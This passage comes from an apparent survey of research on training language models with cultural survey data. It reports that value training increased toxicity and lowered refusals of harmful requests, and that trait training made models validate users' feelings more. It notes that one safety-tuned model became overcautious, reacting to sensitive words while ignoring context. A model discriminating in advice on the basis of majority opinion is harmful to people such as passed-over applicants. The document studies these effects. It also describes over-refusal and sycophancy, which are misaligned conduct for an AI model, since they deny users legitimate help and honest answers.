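| CultureSPA | Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | MMLU | 67.61 | 67.69 |
| CultureSPA | Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | GSM8K | 79.30 | 77.94 |
| CultureSPA | Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | IFEval | 67.84 | 69.13 |
| CuMA | Qwen3-8B | GSM8K, choice of adapters only | | |
| CLCA (Liu and colleagues) | Seven models, 0.5 to 8 billion parameters | None in the main experiments | | |
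| Sahu and colleagues | Tiny Aya, 3.35 billion parameters | Mathematics | | 5 points lower |

The largest loss outside *From Surveys to Narratives* was in Sahu and colleagues' experiment, which did not use survey answers. The losses from survey-style training are mostly small, but few studies looked for them.

### Do models with particular values become more harmful?

Survey training may make an assistant less safe even if it keeps its knowledge, because every training pair rewards the model for answering, even when the subject is sensitive. CultureRL goes further by making evasive replies less likely whenever other replies agree with the majority.

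The most detailed evidence comes from Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*. They trained 154 versions of Llama-2-7B, each on a different profile of Schwartz's ten values. Of these profiles, 140 belonged to real respondents in the European Social Survey, and 14 were artificial extremes, such as a person who cares only about power. Each model learned first to write arguments that suit its profile, and then to predict how strongly someone with that profile would agree with a statement.

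The researchers had the models complete 3,000 toxic sentence openings and 17,700 openings about groups that often face prejudice. They compared the results with those of models trained on unrelated data.

| Version of Llama-2-7B | Probability of toxic text | Negative statements about groups |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.02% | 7.59% |
| Trained on general instructions (Alpaca) | 4.89% | 15.85% |
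| Trained on grammar correction | 5.16% | 11.66% |
| Trained on summarising dialogue | 17.61% | 22.44% |
| Values described in the prompt, no training | 17.71% | 16.31% |
| Trained on value profiles | 30.93% | 18.49% |

Toxicity rose far more after value training than after any other kind. Copying from the training texts can't explain this, since only five of more than 8,000 scored above 50% for toxicity. The results on prejudice are less specific to value training, since negative statements became more common after every kind of training, and most common after training on summaries.

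The increase also didn't extend to every kind of harm. On direct requests for adult content, deception and political campaigning, selected value-trained models scored slightly lower for harmfulness than the untrained one (4.10 against 4.31 for adult content, where 5 is the worst). Such high scores suggest that the untrained Llama had little safety training to lose, so we can't learn much from the study about whether value training makes a modern assistant less likely to refuse harmful requests.

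Choi and colleagues also related each value to different kinds of harm. Models that put more weight on power produced more hate speech but less deception and physical violence, while those that put more weight on hedonism produced more sexual content. With ten values and 25 categories of harm, about a dozen relations would pass the usual 5% test by chance, so individual findings need to be replicated. A second experiment gives firmer support for a causal link. When the prompt told value-trained models to disregard self-direction, their harmfulness score for adult content fell from 4.10 to 2.45, compared with 2.87 under an ordinary safety instruction. But telling a culturally trained model to ignore a value would undo part of its training.

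In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight versions of Llama, OLMo and Mistral models, with 8 to 13 billion parameters, to express one of 15 traits at a time. The models refused harmful requests more often after training for empathy, honesty or legality, and less often after training for deception, violence or creativity. Training for creativity lowered refusals the most, though the violence data contained only 637 examples and the models rarely expressed that trait.

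The models' MMLU and GSM8K scores changed little, so those tests alone would not have revealed the change in safety. All 15 traits also made the models more likely to validate the user's feelings. The traits are styles of behaviour rather than cultures. A culture's survey answers combine many values, so it is hard to predict how training on them would affect refusals overall.

### Cultural training that aims at safety

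Cultural data can make a model safer when the examples concern safety. In *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026), training on preferences between replies to culturally harmful questions cut Mistral-7B's rate of harmful outputs from 71.96% to 3.07%. One such question is how Bengalis exploit the poor, which assumes that they do.

*AdaCultureSafe* (2026) found that models often know the relevant cultural facts but still answer disrespectfully. It trained them to prefer respectful replies based on those facts to replies that are disrespectful or don't use the facts.

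Safety examples can also make a model too cautious. In *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), training Qwen3-8B only on questions with a hidden cultural taboo lowered its accuracy from 0.756 to 0.690. The model had started to react to sensitive words and ignore the context. To counter this overfitting, the researchers added questions based on the WVS.

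Adapting a moderation model to one place needn't weaken its general moderation either. *TWGuard* (2026) adapted a model to Taiwan and tested it on ToxicChat, a general collection of real conversations. The adapted model scored an F1 of 0.645, against 0.538 for the original. The original's score comes from an earlier publication, so differences in set-up may account for some of the gain.

All four projects trained on examples of safe or unsafe behaviour. None of the survey-training studies described so far reports refusal rates for harmful requests before and after training on WVS answers alone, though measuring them would take little effort.

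### When the majority's answer is discriminatory

The training data for CultureLLM's Arabic model gives "Strongly agree" as the answer to whether men make better political leaders than women. A model scores higher on every measure of cultural alignment when it gives the majority's answer, but a safety test could count the same answer as discrimination. Li and colleagues write that they "remain neutral towards the opinions of all different cultures", but a model can't stay neutral between those opinions when it has to recommend a candidate.

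The answer is worth reproducing as a description of public opinion. If 70% of a country agrees with the statement, a women's organisation planning a campaign there needs to know that, and so does a researcher simulating a survey. A model that gave a more acceptable figure would hide the discrimination they want to measure. Its developers would also have to decide which opinions to falsify, replacing the respondents' values with their own.

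The main objection to this is that a statement like "People there believe that men lead better" leaves out the 30% who don't. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* counts misrepresenting a culture's beliefs as a harm in itself. Giving the full distribution of answers, with the country and survey year, mostly answers this objection.

Advice is different. An employer might ask which of two equally qualified people should lead a team, and the model might recommend the man because most people in the country would. One defense is that advice should fit the user's community, and that refusing imposes foreign norms. Li and colleagues similarly complain that GPT-3.5's neutral replies are useless when cultures disagree. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that safety standards differ between cultures and that they ran their own tests only in English.

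But respondents gave their view on a general statement, not on whether they would accept being passed over for a job. The decision harms the woman who loses the position, and she may be among the 30%. Majority support doesn't make the decision fair, and the decision may be illegal in the country concerned. A model that many employers use would also apply the majority's view at all of them, including those that don't share it.

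The complaint about foreign norms is strongest when the advice affects only the user. Someone who wants to follow tradition in their own life can say so, and the model can help without guessing their values from their nationality. The complaint is much weaker when the decision harms someone else. This is a reason for the model to reproduce discriminatory answers when describing what people think, but not to act on them when giving advice. Some cases fall in between. If a woman asks whether to stand for the local council, the model can usefully warn her about hostile voters, but telling her not to stand because of them would enforce the majority's view.

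The wording of the training data may affect whether a model can keep its predictions about a culture separate from its own decisions. CultureLLM's training pairs use questions such as "Do you agree…?" and train the model to answer as itself. Cao and colleagues ask how people from a named country would respond, so the answer is a prediction about others. That seems safer, but nobody has shown that such predictions don't influence the model's own decisions.

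Researchers could test this with pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. Let

$$D = P(\text{recommend} \mid \text{man}) - P(\text{recommend} \mid \text{woman}),$$

measured before and after training, alongside the model's error on the survey question. Good descriptive training would bring the predicted share close to 70% and leave $D$ near zero. If $D$ rose as the prediction improved, the model would have learned to discriminate as well as to report discrimination. The same test would work for nationality, using the WVS question about hiring immigrants.
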